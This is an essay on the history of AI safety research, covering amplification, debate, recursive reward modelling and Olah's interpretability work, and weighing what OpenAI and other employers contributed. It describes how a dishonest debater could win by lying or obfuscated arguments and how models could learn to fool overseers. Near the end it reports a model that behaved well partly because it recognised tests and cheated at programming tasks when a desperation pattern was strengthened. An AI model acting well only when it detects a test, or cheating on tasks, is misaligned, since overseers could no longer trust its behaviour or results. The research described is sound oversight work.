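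| January 2016 | *Humans consulting HCH* | A person answers questions with the help of a machine that imitates the same person, who has the same machine |
| February 2016 | *ALBA* | A weak AI, given more time and many copies of itself, oversees the training of a stronger one, and the process repeats |
| October 2016 | *Capability amplification* | A separate statement of the hardest step, which is to make an AI more capable without changing what it is trying to do |

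HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", so the name contains itself. Suppose Hugh must answer a hard question and can ask a machine smaller ones. The machine answers exactly as Hugh would if he had such a machine, so each answer comes from another Hugh who can ask questions of his own. HCH is the answer that this endless hierarchy of Hughs would give. Nobody could build it, but it serves as an ideal for amplification.

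Christiano wrote the first of these posts a year before OpenAI's founders announced the company. The two from early 2016 came out within about three months of the announcement, while he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. OpenAI could have influenced only the October post much, because he had started doing some work there by that summer. That post mainly restates a problem that *ALBA* had already raised.

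The posts did not show that anyone could train a neural network this way. The teacher in amplification is partly made of copies of the student, so both change during training, and early mistakes could spread. The best evidence that such a loop could work came from other researchers. In 2017, Thomas Anthony and colleagues at University College London trained a network to play the board game Hex by having it imitate moves that a search program found with the network's help. DeepMind used much the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which it announced that October. Christiano published a post about the resemblance to amplification the same month.

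In a board game, however, the rules determine who has won. Amplification is for questions with no such rule, so the person has to decide what counts as success.

### One question, step by step

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. One person's judgement of the whole plan may be poor, and waiting to see how each design turns out would take about ten years. Amplification would work like this:

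1. The person splits "Which design is better?" into smaller questions, such as which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each.
2. Separate copies of the AI answer these questions.
3. The person reads the answers and combines them into a verdict. This includes value judgements, such as how much extra cost a shorter wait is worth.
4. Training adjusts the AI so that it gives this verdict directly when someone asks the original question.
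5. The improved AI becomes the assistant for the next round.

At first the AI's answers are random, so the person has to work without its help and can answer only easy questions. The AI learns to copy those answers, and the person can then use it for the easy parts of slightly harder questions. For example, the person might at first have to split "Which costs less?" into construction, maintenance and disruption, but later the AI can answer it directly.

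If every question splits into three, ten levels of splitting produce 59,049 questions at the bottom. The person never has to work through them all, because each round of training needs only one level of splitting. A finished AI should give roughly the answer that a huge team of copies of the person would have reached, without going through the same steps.

To save more of the person's time, Christiano and his co-authors train a second network, $H'$, to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. The AI, $X$, learns to match $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$, the answers that $H'$ gives with the help of several copies of $X$.

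All this assumes that a person with several copies of the AI can do better than one copy alone. Any gain is enough, even if it is small and the splitting is inefficient. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that the proposal hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the copies, and Ngo broadly agrees with him.

Irving worried more specifically that people would leave out important questions. Someone comparing job applicants may be swayed by whether a name sounds black or white. If they never think to ask about this, the assistants will answer every other question and the bias will remain.

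### The 2018 experiment

Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five artificial problems. One resembles shuffling 64 cards in exactly the same way over and over, and asking where a given card will be after, say, 40 shuffles. This splits neatly in two: find where the card is after 20 shuffles, then find where a card in that position goes after 20 more. In the other problems, the network had to:

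- find the shortest route between two of 64 points
- find the label that belongs to a group of connected points
- work out the value of a variable at the end of a chain of definitions
- add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern

The network was a small transformer. Judging by its reported dimensions, it had roughly 30 million parameters, about a quarter as many as OpenAI's first GPT. The problems started small and grew whenever the network reached 85% accuracy.

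On all five problems, the network learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Amplification required the expert to give between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question and combine the results, while ordinary training required tens of millions of correct answers.

But the expert was a short program written by the researchers, not a person, and every problem had a correct answer that a computer could find. Christiano and his co-authors admit that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments showed that the loop can be stable when the teacher depends on the student, which was reasonable to doubt in 2018. They therefore demonstrated the training procedure, but not scalable oversight.

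A network of this size fits on one graphics card, and the expert was free. Christiano could have run the experiment at Berkeley if he had found somebody to share the programming. At OpenAI he shared it with Amodei and with Buck Shlegeris, who left before the paper came out. Finding someone elsewhere might have taken him some months.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (December 2020) described many of its proposals as uses of the amplification framework. OpenAI did not publish its first substantial attempt to use the idea on large models until 2021, when versions of GPT-3 learned to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries.

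### How Irving arrived at debate

In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving gave the fullest account of where debate came from. He said he came to the idea by thinking about amplification and "talking a bunch with Paul Christiano".

He had started with an AI whose answers people could not check. A second AI could be trained to explain the answers, but people might not understand the explanations either, so they would need a third AI to explain those, and so on. This seemed ridiculous to him for a long time, until he saw what DeepMind had done with AlphaGo. If each AI looked for flaws in what the previous one had said, the endless chain would become a two-player zero-sum game, and machine learning had just turned out to be very good at such games.

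This account matches *AI safety via debate* (2018), in which Irving, Christiano and Amodei write that they found debate while trying to understand amplification better. It is harder to reconcile with Christiano's memory that Irving was already keen on debate when he joined OpenAI in mid-2017. Irving recalled being struck that AlphaGo used search during training to improve the data the network learned from. This describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind did not announce until October 2017. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 used search mainly during games.

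So either Christiano remembers the idea as a few months older than it was, or Irving has confused two versions of AlphaGo. If the 2016 program inspired Irving, he may have thought of debate at Google Brain. He already knew some people working on AI safety by then, since *Concrete Problems* thanked him for comments that June. If AlphaGo Zero inspired him, he was working at OpenAI, where Christiano was a colleague.

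The idea depended on Christiano's earlier work and on DeepMind's published research. OpenAI contributed by making it easy for Irving and Christiano to talk. This may have mattered, because Irving describes a long exchange of ideas that reading a blog might not have replaced.

### How a debate works

Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one said the most useful true things. Alice and Bob are usually copies of the same network, so the network learns by playing against itself. After training, people can skip the debate and use the network's opening answer.

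Irving and his co-authors use the example of where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate goes on until one side has nothing to say that could change the judge's mind.

Good players pick the strongest reply available, so a short exchange can stand in for all the arguments they could have had about each destination. A judge who can compare two destinations could find the best of a thousand in a debate of two statements, because Alice loses if she names any destination that Bob can beat. Amplification would need about ten levels of splitting to find it by comparing pairs.

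Debate depends on the claim that lying in the game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as something to test, and it could easily be false for some subjects. People tend to accept bad arguments for things they already believe. They may also fail to follow a long debate even when they could check each step.

### Why a limited judge might be enough

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Three of its classes matter here:

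- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.
- NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one might take far longer.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes everything in P and NP, and almost certainly much more.

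Irving and his co-authors replace the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$. With no debaters, the program can only settle questions in P. If one AI proposes a solution $x$ and the program checks it, they can settle questions in NP. If Bob may then reply with $y$, Alice wins when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y) = 1$$

In words, she has an answer $x$ to the question $q$ that the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can solve every problem in PSPACE.

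Counting prime numbers shows how debate works. There are 172 primes below 1,024, of which 97 are below 512 and 75 are above it. Suppose Alice says 173. She also has to give a count for each half, and if those counts add up to 173, at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, Alice splits that range in half again, and after ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime. If the limit had 300 digits, nobody could count the primes one by one, but the debate would need only about 1,000 rounds.

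The proof takes a few lines and rests on a standard textbook result. Computer scientists had studied similar contests for decades. In 1993, Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor published a paper on "debate systems", in which two players argue before a polynomial-time judge. Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory and Irving had one in computer science, so either could have supplied the mathematics. The new idea in 2018 was to use debate to train AI safely.

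The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never makes a mistake. In the prime example, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, which is far beyond any real computer when the limit has 300 digits. Irving's own example was a debater who says that there are no black swans. If there is one and the opponent is too weak to find it, the debater wins by lying.

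Some questions are also poorly suited to debate. To debate the average height of everyone in the world, the players would have to split the population repeatedly until they reached one person. A weather forecast based on intuition from past weather might have no short argument to support it. Irving and his co-authors therefore call the link to complexity theory an analogy. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later dealt with part of the problem by limiting the honest debater's computing time.

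### Debating over a few pixels

For their only machine experiment, Irving and his co-authors used MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that received only four or six pixels of each picture. Two players took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They had to show each pixel's true value but could choose misleading pixels.

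The researchers ran two versions. In the version that was easier for the liar, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win. In the other, the liar had to name a false digit at the start and stick to it.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change the story | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

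Debate made the judge much more accurate, especially when the liar had to commit to an answer. Most of the successful lies were claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The players could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not show a blank space where an 8 would have a line.

This comparison makes debate look somewhat better than it should. A judge given random pixels had no help, while in the debates a player who knew the right answer chose half of the pixels. An honest helper with no opponent would also have raised the judge's accuracy, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the players arguing against each other. Still, the honest player usually won even though the liar revealed just as many pixels.

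The researchers didn't train the debaters either, but used a search program that chose each pixel after trying 10,000 continuations on the judge. This gave the program far more information about the judge than an AI would have about a person. It tried each of the nine possible lies three times, so it needed about 1.6 million judgements per picture in the six-pixel version. But the judge was a tiny network copied from a beginner's tutorial for Google's TensorFlow, so by a rough estimate, one graphics chip could have done the work in a few days.

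The people who helped came from several institutions. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, Olah, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley helped design experiments. Leike and Krakovna at DeepMind and Rohin Shah at Berkeley commented on early versions of the idea. Irving and his co-authors also had useful discussions at a retreat that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute ran in January 2018.

### People debating physics

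Irving wanted AI systems to debate in ordinary language, but in 2018 the models were too weak. OpenAI's growing language models didn't solve this quickly. In March 2019, Irving said the team was still having one model answer a question and a person judge the answer. AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) was still about how to make language models good enough to debate usefully.

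The team therefore used people as debaters. In an early game, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued in front of a judge who couldn't see it about which animal it showed. Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge. Irving and his co-authors found it extremely hard to lie successfully, but they played only informally.

Debates on harder subjects went less smoothly. Irving took the honest side in a debate about what quantum computers can do. The judge misunderstood the question at the start and nobody noticed, so the honest case seemed harder to make than it was. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that nobody on the project had experience running experiments on people. At the time, he and his colleague Amanda Askell were writing a paper calling for social scientists to join the field.

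Beth Barnes worked on this problem with Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates on puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

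They began with free-form debates and planned to have many online workers judge them. They worried about the quality of the judging, so they switched to smart, motivated judges. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when the judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion away from their weak points.

In response, Barnes and colleagues required debaters to settle on one disputed claim, and the next round was only about that claim. But arguments were limited to 250 characters, so a dishonest debater could be vague and decide later what the words had meant.

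The team then added cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before the opponent knew which answer would be most convenient. People can't be copied as AI systems can, so the researchers had to approximate this, for instance with teams of two who couldn't communicate. A vague debater now had to settle the details in advance or risk contradicting a teammate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a larger class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Barnes and her colleagues thought it also helped in practice.

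The remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could present an argument that contained a mistake but was too big for either side to understand fully. Suppose the argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't tell where the mistake is. If she challenges a step at random, she has a 1% chance of finding it. Under the rules, an argument counts as sound if the opponent can't show a flaw.

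In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano published a fuller account of this and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is a serious objection to debate because it removes the advantage that honest players were supposed to have. The PSPACE theorem doesn't answer the objection, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the wrong step. On the AXRP podcast (2021) the following spring, Barnes discussed a technique that might add to debate and what she had learned from the human debates.

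OpenAI deserves credit for this negative result because it paid several researchers and a group of contractors to spend months looking for ways to break one of its own proposals. But the researchers and contractors used no language models and almost no computing, so a psychology department or a small nonprofit could have done the same work. Ought, a nonprofit whose board included Christiano, was already studying how people split up hard questions.

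### Who supplied what

| | The main researcher | Colleagues and outsiders | OpenAI's equipment and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification: the idea | Christiano, nearly all of it by October 2016 | Little on record | None for the main posts |
| Amplification: the 2018 experiment | Christiano, the method | Shlegeris and Amodei; a network design from Google | Salaries and modest computing |
| Debate: the idea | Irving, who turned a chain of explanations into a game | Christiano, through amplification and many conversations; DeepMind, through AlphaGo | Salaries, if Irving had the idea after mid-2017 |
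| Debate: the image experiment | Irving | Christiano and Amodei; advice on design from Achiam, Olah and Hadfield-Menell | Perhaps a few days on one graphics chip |
| Debate: the human experiments | Barnes | Christiano, Ouyang and Irving; Chelsea Voss, who inspired cross-examination | Salaries and paid contractors |

If OpenAI had never existed, Christiano would still have had the idea of amplification, and a small experiment would probably have followed within a year of the real one. Debate is less certain. Irving might have stayed at Google Brain, where he could have read Christiano's posts and DeepMind's papers but would have had fewer chances to talk to Christiano. It seems plausible that he would have written the debate paper a year or two later, or that other work would have kept him from writing it.

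Without Christiano, both ideas might have come much later. Several groups were close to training agents from human preferences in 2017, but it is hard to name one that was close to amplification. His counterfactual credit, as a share of the work's value, is therefore larger here than for RLHF. That value was still unclear in 2020, when nobody had shown that either method could supervise an AI on a question beyond human ability.

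### DeepMind's version

Leike and five co-authors proposed a third method, recursive reward modelling, at DeepMind in November 2018. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* starts from the same procedure as RLHF. When the agent's work becomes too hard for a person to judge, agents trained earlier in the same way help the person judge it.

They give the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take a person far too long, so other AI systems summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and a person can train an AI to do it with ordinary feedback. The person can then use these systems' reports to judge the novel.

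The main difference from the 2018 amplification experiment is what the AI learns from. In that experiment, it learned by imitating the combined answer of the expert and the assistants. In Leike's method, it learns from the approval of a person who has assistants, so it could find solutions that the person would never have thought of, but also ways to fool the person. Leike and his co-authors leave open whether small mistakes by the early assistants would grow as later agents came to depend on them, and they had not yet tested the recursive part.

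This might look like evidence that such ideas were in the air and would have appeared at another company anyway. But Leike was hardly an independent inventor:

- He and two of his co-authors, Martic and Legg, had written the 2017 paper on human preferences with Christiano and Amodei.
- He had commented on early versions of debate before its publication in May 2018.
- He and Irving were also co-authors of another 2018 paper on learning from human feedback in Atari games, with Amodei and others from DeepMind.
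- His own paper describes recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification, and credits Irving and his co-authors with the comparison to complexity theory.
- He and his co-authors thank Christiano, Irving, Barnes and Amodei for detailed comments.

The paper is better evidence about DeepMind as an employer. DeepMind paid Leike to develop this kind of idea and let him publish it under the company's name, with one of its founders as a co-author. Christiano or Irving could probably have done similar work there.

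It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened without Christiano. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as three proposals that may well be equivalent. Amplification was Christiano's own, and the other two came from people who had written papers with him.

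## Did Chris Olah's interpretability research need OpenAI?

Olah's interpretability research mostly did not need OpenAI. He worked on the same question at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in turn, so of the five careers, his allows the most direct comparison of employers. During most of his time at OpenAI, his team studied a network that Google had built and anyone could download. OpenAI gave him several good colleagues, time for slow work and, near the end, one unusual model of its own to study.

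### Before OpenAI

Olah wanted to know how neural networks do things that nobody knows how to program directly. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, a 2021 interview, he said the question had obsessed him since he was 19. He had left university and was living on a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. Michael Nielsen, who was writing a textbook on neural networks, treated him like a graduate student for six months to a year. Yoshua Bengio then accepted him as a doctoral student at the University of Montreal, but Olah interned at Google for two years instead.

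Montreal would have suited Olah because Bengio and three colleagues there published the first version of feature visualization in 2009, a technique Olah later developed at Google.

### Feature visualization

Each unit in a neural network, or neuron, produces a number called its activation, which depends on the input. Feature visualization searches for the picture $x$ that makes a chosen neuron's activation $a(x)$ as high as possible:

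1. Start with random noise.
2. Calculate how the activation would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker.
3. Adjust all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, used 2,560 steps for each picture.

Searching photographs for the ones that activate a neuron most is easier than generating a picture, but it can mislead. Dogs' eyes and fur usually appear together, so photographs may not show which one activates the neuron. A generated picture contains only what raised the activation.

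On its own, this procedure produces fine patterns that activate the neuron but don't resemble anything real. Olah and his co-authors therefore shifted, rotated and resized the picture slightly at random before each step, which removes patterns that depend on exact pixel positions. They also adjusted broad and fine patterns separately instead of changing pixels one by one. Alexander Mordvintsev had found an early form of this second technique, and he wrote much of the code.

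They studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. One pass through it takes about 3 billion arithmetic operations, and finding the effect of each pixel roughly doubles that. Making a picture repeats this about 2,500 times, for a total of about 15 trillion operations. A student could have afforded a 2017 gaming card, which at a tenth of its top speed could make a picture in about 15 seconds, and one for each of the network's 10,000 or so neurons in less than two days.

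Olah's next article, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), with Arvind Satyanarayan and others, combined these pictures with estimates of how much each neuron contributed to a decision. The estimate is the neuron's activation multiplied by how much the final score rises per unit of activation. If a neuron for floppy ears has an activation of 3, and each extra unit adds 0.5 to the score for "labrador", its estimated contribution is 1.5 points. Satyanarayan was a visiting researcher at Google. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced on Google's blog that anyone could use the team's software, Lucid, or reproduce the pictures in a web browser.

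In the article, Olah and his co-authors also proposed letting people give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, and warned that training on this feedback might teach the model to fool people. They thanked Amodei and Christiano, who were both at OpenAI, for conversations about interpretability and safety, so Olah could evidently talk to OpenAI's safety researchers without working there. He had been friends with Amodei since about 2012, which probably helps explain why he joined OpenAI later in 2018.

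### How a circuit detects a curve

At OpenAI, Olah moved from asking what a neuron responds to towards asking how the network computes the response. A neuron adds up the activations in the layer before it, each multiplied by a weight, and gives zero if the total is negative:

$$a_j = \max\Bigl(0,\ \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i + b_j\Bigr)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_{ij}$ and the constant $b_j$. A circuit is a group of neurons and the weights that connect them.

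*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the first of the Circuits articles, explains this with neurons that detect curves. Each neuron responds to curves that face a particular direction and have a radius of about 60 pixels. It gets much of its input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer. Each of those connects to it through a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the picture.

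The weights from a simpler detector that faces the same way are positive along a curve in the grid, and the weights from one that faces the opposite way are negative along that curve. In an invented example, five positions along an arch each have a weight of 1 for the matching detector and −1 for the opposite one. An arch in the picture sets off the matching detector at all five positions, so the total is 5 and the neuron fires. An upside-down arch sets off the opposite detector instead, so the total is −5 and the neuron outputs zero. A straight line might set off both detectors weakly, and their contributions would cancel.

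The researchers checked this account by generating pictures, drawing artificial curves and rotating photographs. They found that as one detector stopped responding, the next one in the family started. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built an artificial network from scratch that detected curves in the same way. This is a strong test, because a wrong explanation would probably have produced a detector that didn't work.

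All of this work used InceptionV1, the network Olah had studied at Google. One neuron appears in both the 2017 and 2020 articles. It responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which have nothing obvious in common. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, and called this superposition. This makes circuits hard to read, since a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for 25 things.

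Olah and his coauthors also suggested that different networks learn the same features and circuits. They had found curve detectors in several other image classifiers, but admitted that their evidence for the general claim was anecdotal. If the claim is true, it weakens the case for working at a company with its own models, because researchers could learn much of the same science by studying a public model.

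### What OpenAI added to Circuits

OpenAI's largest contribution was the people who worked with Olah. Olah began trying to explain neurons from their weights in 2018 and built the first tools for it. Gabriel Goh then found the first pattern that recurs across circuits, Nick Cammarata studied much larger circuits and did the detailed work on curves, and Michael Petrov helped build the software. All three wrote *Zoom In* with Olah, Ludwig Schubert and Shan Carter. Schubert and Carter had already worked with Olah on the Google articles.

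OpenAI also paid for the researchers' time. Olah and colleagues mention "thousands of hours" of studying individual neurons. A doctoral student works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so a university group could have done this, but few supervisors would have let several students spend years studying the insides of one old image classifier. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he was making "a big bet" that people could understand neural networks with enough effort, and that most others weren't making it.

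The journal Distill provides a partial test of whether outsiders could have done the work. Olah and Carter launched it in 2017 to publish clear explanations of machine learning with interactive diagrams, and it published all the Google and OpenAI articles described here. For the Circuits articles, Distill invited anyone to join an online discussion channel, propose an article or ask for a small project. By mid-2020, the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits.

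The journal listed nine Circuits articles by a total of nine people, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI. Outsiders had access to the network, the software and free advice, but they produced little of the published work, probably because they lacked paid time and colleagues who also believed in the research. Google could have provided both. It had already supported the research for several years, and Olah and his co-authors had thanked Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado for the environment at Google Brain. If Olah had stayed at Google, the first Circuits articles would probably have appeared within about a year of their actual date, though perhaps fewer of them.

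### Multimodal neurons

OpenAI's own models mattered more to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which studied CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. The paper found neurons near the end of the network that respond to the same idea in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of his written name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana".

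Neuroscientists had reported similar cells in people in 2005, including one that responded both to pictures of the actress Halle Berry and to her name. The discovery of such neurons in CLIP also exposed a weakness in the model, which could classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

OpenAI's staff deserve much of the credit for this work. Alec Radford developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and advised Goh every week. Goh led the project and discovered multimodal neurons, and he and Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron. Olah mentored the team, helped frame the article, and wrote the part about neurons that respond to regions of the world.

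In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that the research "wouldn't have been possible" without access to state-of-the-art models and close work with the people building them. Training CLIP was beyond a university's means. OpenAI used 400 million captioned pictures, and the largest version of the type Goh's team studied took 18 days to train on 592 graphics chips. Studying CLIP took far less computing power. OpenAI released two smaller versions in January 2021, two months before the team's article. When the article came out, OpenAI also released the medium-sized version that the team had mainly studied.

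So an outside group could have started in January 2021 and might have found the same neurons within a year. Google announced a similar model, ALIGN, that February, and Olah might have studied it if he had stayed at Google. OpenAI's contribution was therefore a head start of some months to a year or two, assuming somebody would have built and shared such a model, and it was larger without that assumption.

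Outside OpenAI, Oikarinen and Weng soon used CLIP to label every neuron in a layer of a large vision model in tens of minutes (*CLIP-Dissect*, 2022). *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) described neurons in a language model that turn image features into related words.

### Why Olah left for Anthropic

Olah told 80,000 Hours that he expected the most useful safety research to require the largest models, because they behave differently from small ones. Some large language models, for example, gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. He estimated that researchers who worked on other people's models were one to three years behind. He thought even safety researchers at a company that trained large models could be six months to a year behind if they didn't work closely with the people doing the training.

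Olah didn't say that OpenAI had this problem, and he gave the work on CLIP as an example of the close cooperation he wanted. In the same interview, he said that interpretability suits researchers with small budgets, since one group can train a model and many others can study it. The two arguments are compatible if outsiders can do good research on older models but can't check the newest ones in time. But he was recruiting for Anthropic when he made the first argument. The second fits his record up to that point better, since the largest circuit his team had understood carefully had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions.

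### From small transformers to Claude

Anthropic's first interpretability results didn't require large models either. In December 2021, Nelson Elhage, Olah and colleagues published a mathematical account of transformers with at most two layers, small enough for anyone to train on one graphics card. They found small circuits that continue repeated text. If "Mr Dursley" appears early in a passage, such a circuit makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mr". In 2022 they used even smaller networks to study superposition.

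Ngo is critical of much of Anthropic's research, but in *What just happened?* he makes an exception for Olah's team, especially its work before sparse autoencoders. Much of that early work used networks that a university could have trained.

Sparse autoencoders are an answer to the problem of the cat-and-car neuron. They rewrite a layer's activations, $x$, as a sum of patterns $d_i$, each multiplied by a strength $f_i$ that is zero or positive:

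$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum but penalises the total strength, so only a few patterns are active at a time. Cats and cars can then have separate patterns even if they share neurons. Anthropic's team published its first results with this method in October 2023, on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons.

Researchers outside Anthropic got similar results at about the same time. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published theirs in September 2023, using small public models from EleutherAI, and Lee Sharkey and colleagues had described early experiments in December 2022. Both groups built on Anthropic's account of superposition, so their work wasn't independent of Olah's, but it didn't require Anthropic's models.

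In 2024, Anthropic's team found up to 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs, much like the Spider-Man neuron in CLIP. In March 2025, the team traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often identified possible rhymes before starting the second line. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

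| Research | Olah's employer | Model studied | Could outsiders get it? | Computing for the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, 2017 | Google | InceptionV1 (Google) | Yes | About 15 seconds a picture on a gaming card |
| Circuits, 2020 to 2021 | OpenAI | Mainly InceptionV1 (Google) | Yes | Similar, plus thousands of hours of people's time |
| Multimodal neurons, 2021 | OpenAI | CLIP (OpenAI) | Smaller versions two months earlier | No total published, but far less than training CLIP |
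| Transformer circuits, 2021 | Anthropic | Transformers with up to two layers (Anthropic) | Easy to train their own | Probably one graphics card |
| Sparse features, 2023 | Anthropic | A one-layer transformer (Anthropic) | Easy to train their own | No total published |
| Sparse features, 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | No | No total published |
| Circuit tracing, 2025 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | No | No total published |

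Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope gives an idea of what this research costs on larger models. In 2024, the company trained hundreds of sparse autoencoders on its open Gemma 2 models and released them for free. The training took over 700 petaflop/s-days of computing, more than a fifth of what GPT-3's training took. Few universities could have paid for that, but any university could use the results. In 2025, Anthropic also released software for tracing circuits in open models.

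Some later results did require a company's newest model. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal features that respond when a situation looks like an artificial test. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests, which suggests it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests. In 2026, they reported that strengthening a pattern associated with desperation in the same model made it more likely to cheat at programming tasks. Outsiders couldn't have run either experiment without Anthropic's permission, and the first was useful mainly because it came before the release. But Olah had left OpenAI more than four years before these experiments.

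## Could other employers have offered the same colleagues and conditions?

Until about 2018, DeepMind or Google Brain could have given Christiano, Amodei and Irving nearly everything they used at OpenAI, including each other as colleagues. Between 2018 and 2020 OpenAI became harder to replace, because it had a team working on human feedback alongside a team training ever larger language models. Google Brain had only the language models, and DeepMind had only the safety team.

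### What the colleagues did

Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he first considered demonstrating learning from human preferences with synthetic feedback, in which a program answers only as many questions as a person realistically could. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that using real people from the start would be more convincing.

This advice changed what the experiment could prove. A program can pick the better of two clips only if someone has already defined "better", so synthetic feedback could never have taught a robot to do a backflip when nobody knew how to score one. It also couldn't have shown that real people, who are slow and make mistakes, were good enough teachers. But other managers might have given the same advice. Researchers in Texas had been using human trainers in their TAMER work since 2009 and were unlikely to suggest replacing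 them with a program.

Amodei's website calls him the co-inventor of RLHF. That is fair for the demonstration, which he shaped and supervised, but generous for the idea, since Christiano had written about it in 2015 and other researchers had trained agents on people's preferences before that.

Radford's help with the first language model prototype would have been harder to find elsewhere. In April 2017 he and two OpenAI colleagues had described a network that learned to write product reviews from 82 million Amazon examples. Few people had trained language models on that scale, and many of those who had were at Google. But Christiano and Radford shelved their prototype, so Radford's early help contributed little to the published results. He mattered more as the main developer of GPT and GPT-2, which gave Irving's team models worth training.

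Christiano already thought that language models were the most important place to study human feedback, but he writes that Irving believed it more strongly, and Irving started a larger team in 2018. That team had to build much of its own software for training language models because colleagues were still developing GPT-2. Irving had worked on TensorFlow at Google and knew how to build such software. He therefore deserves more credit for the 2019 result, and the company's tools deserve less, than the arrival of GPT-2 that year might suggest.

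### Two names on four papers

| Paper | Amodei's employer | Christiano's position | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | Google Brain | Doctoral student at Berkeley, some work for OpenAI | Olah and Mané (Google Brain), Steinhardt (Stanford), Schulman (OpenAI) |
| Human preferences, June 2017 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Brown (probably OpenAI), Leike, Martic and Legg (DeepMind) |
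| Debate, May 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Irving (OpenAI) |
| Amplification, October 2018 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Shlegeris (OpenAI at the time of the work) |

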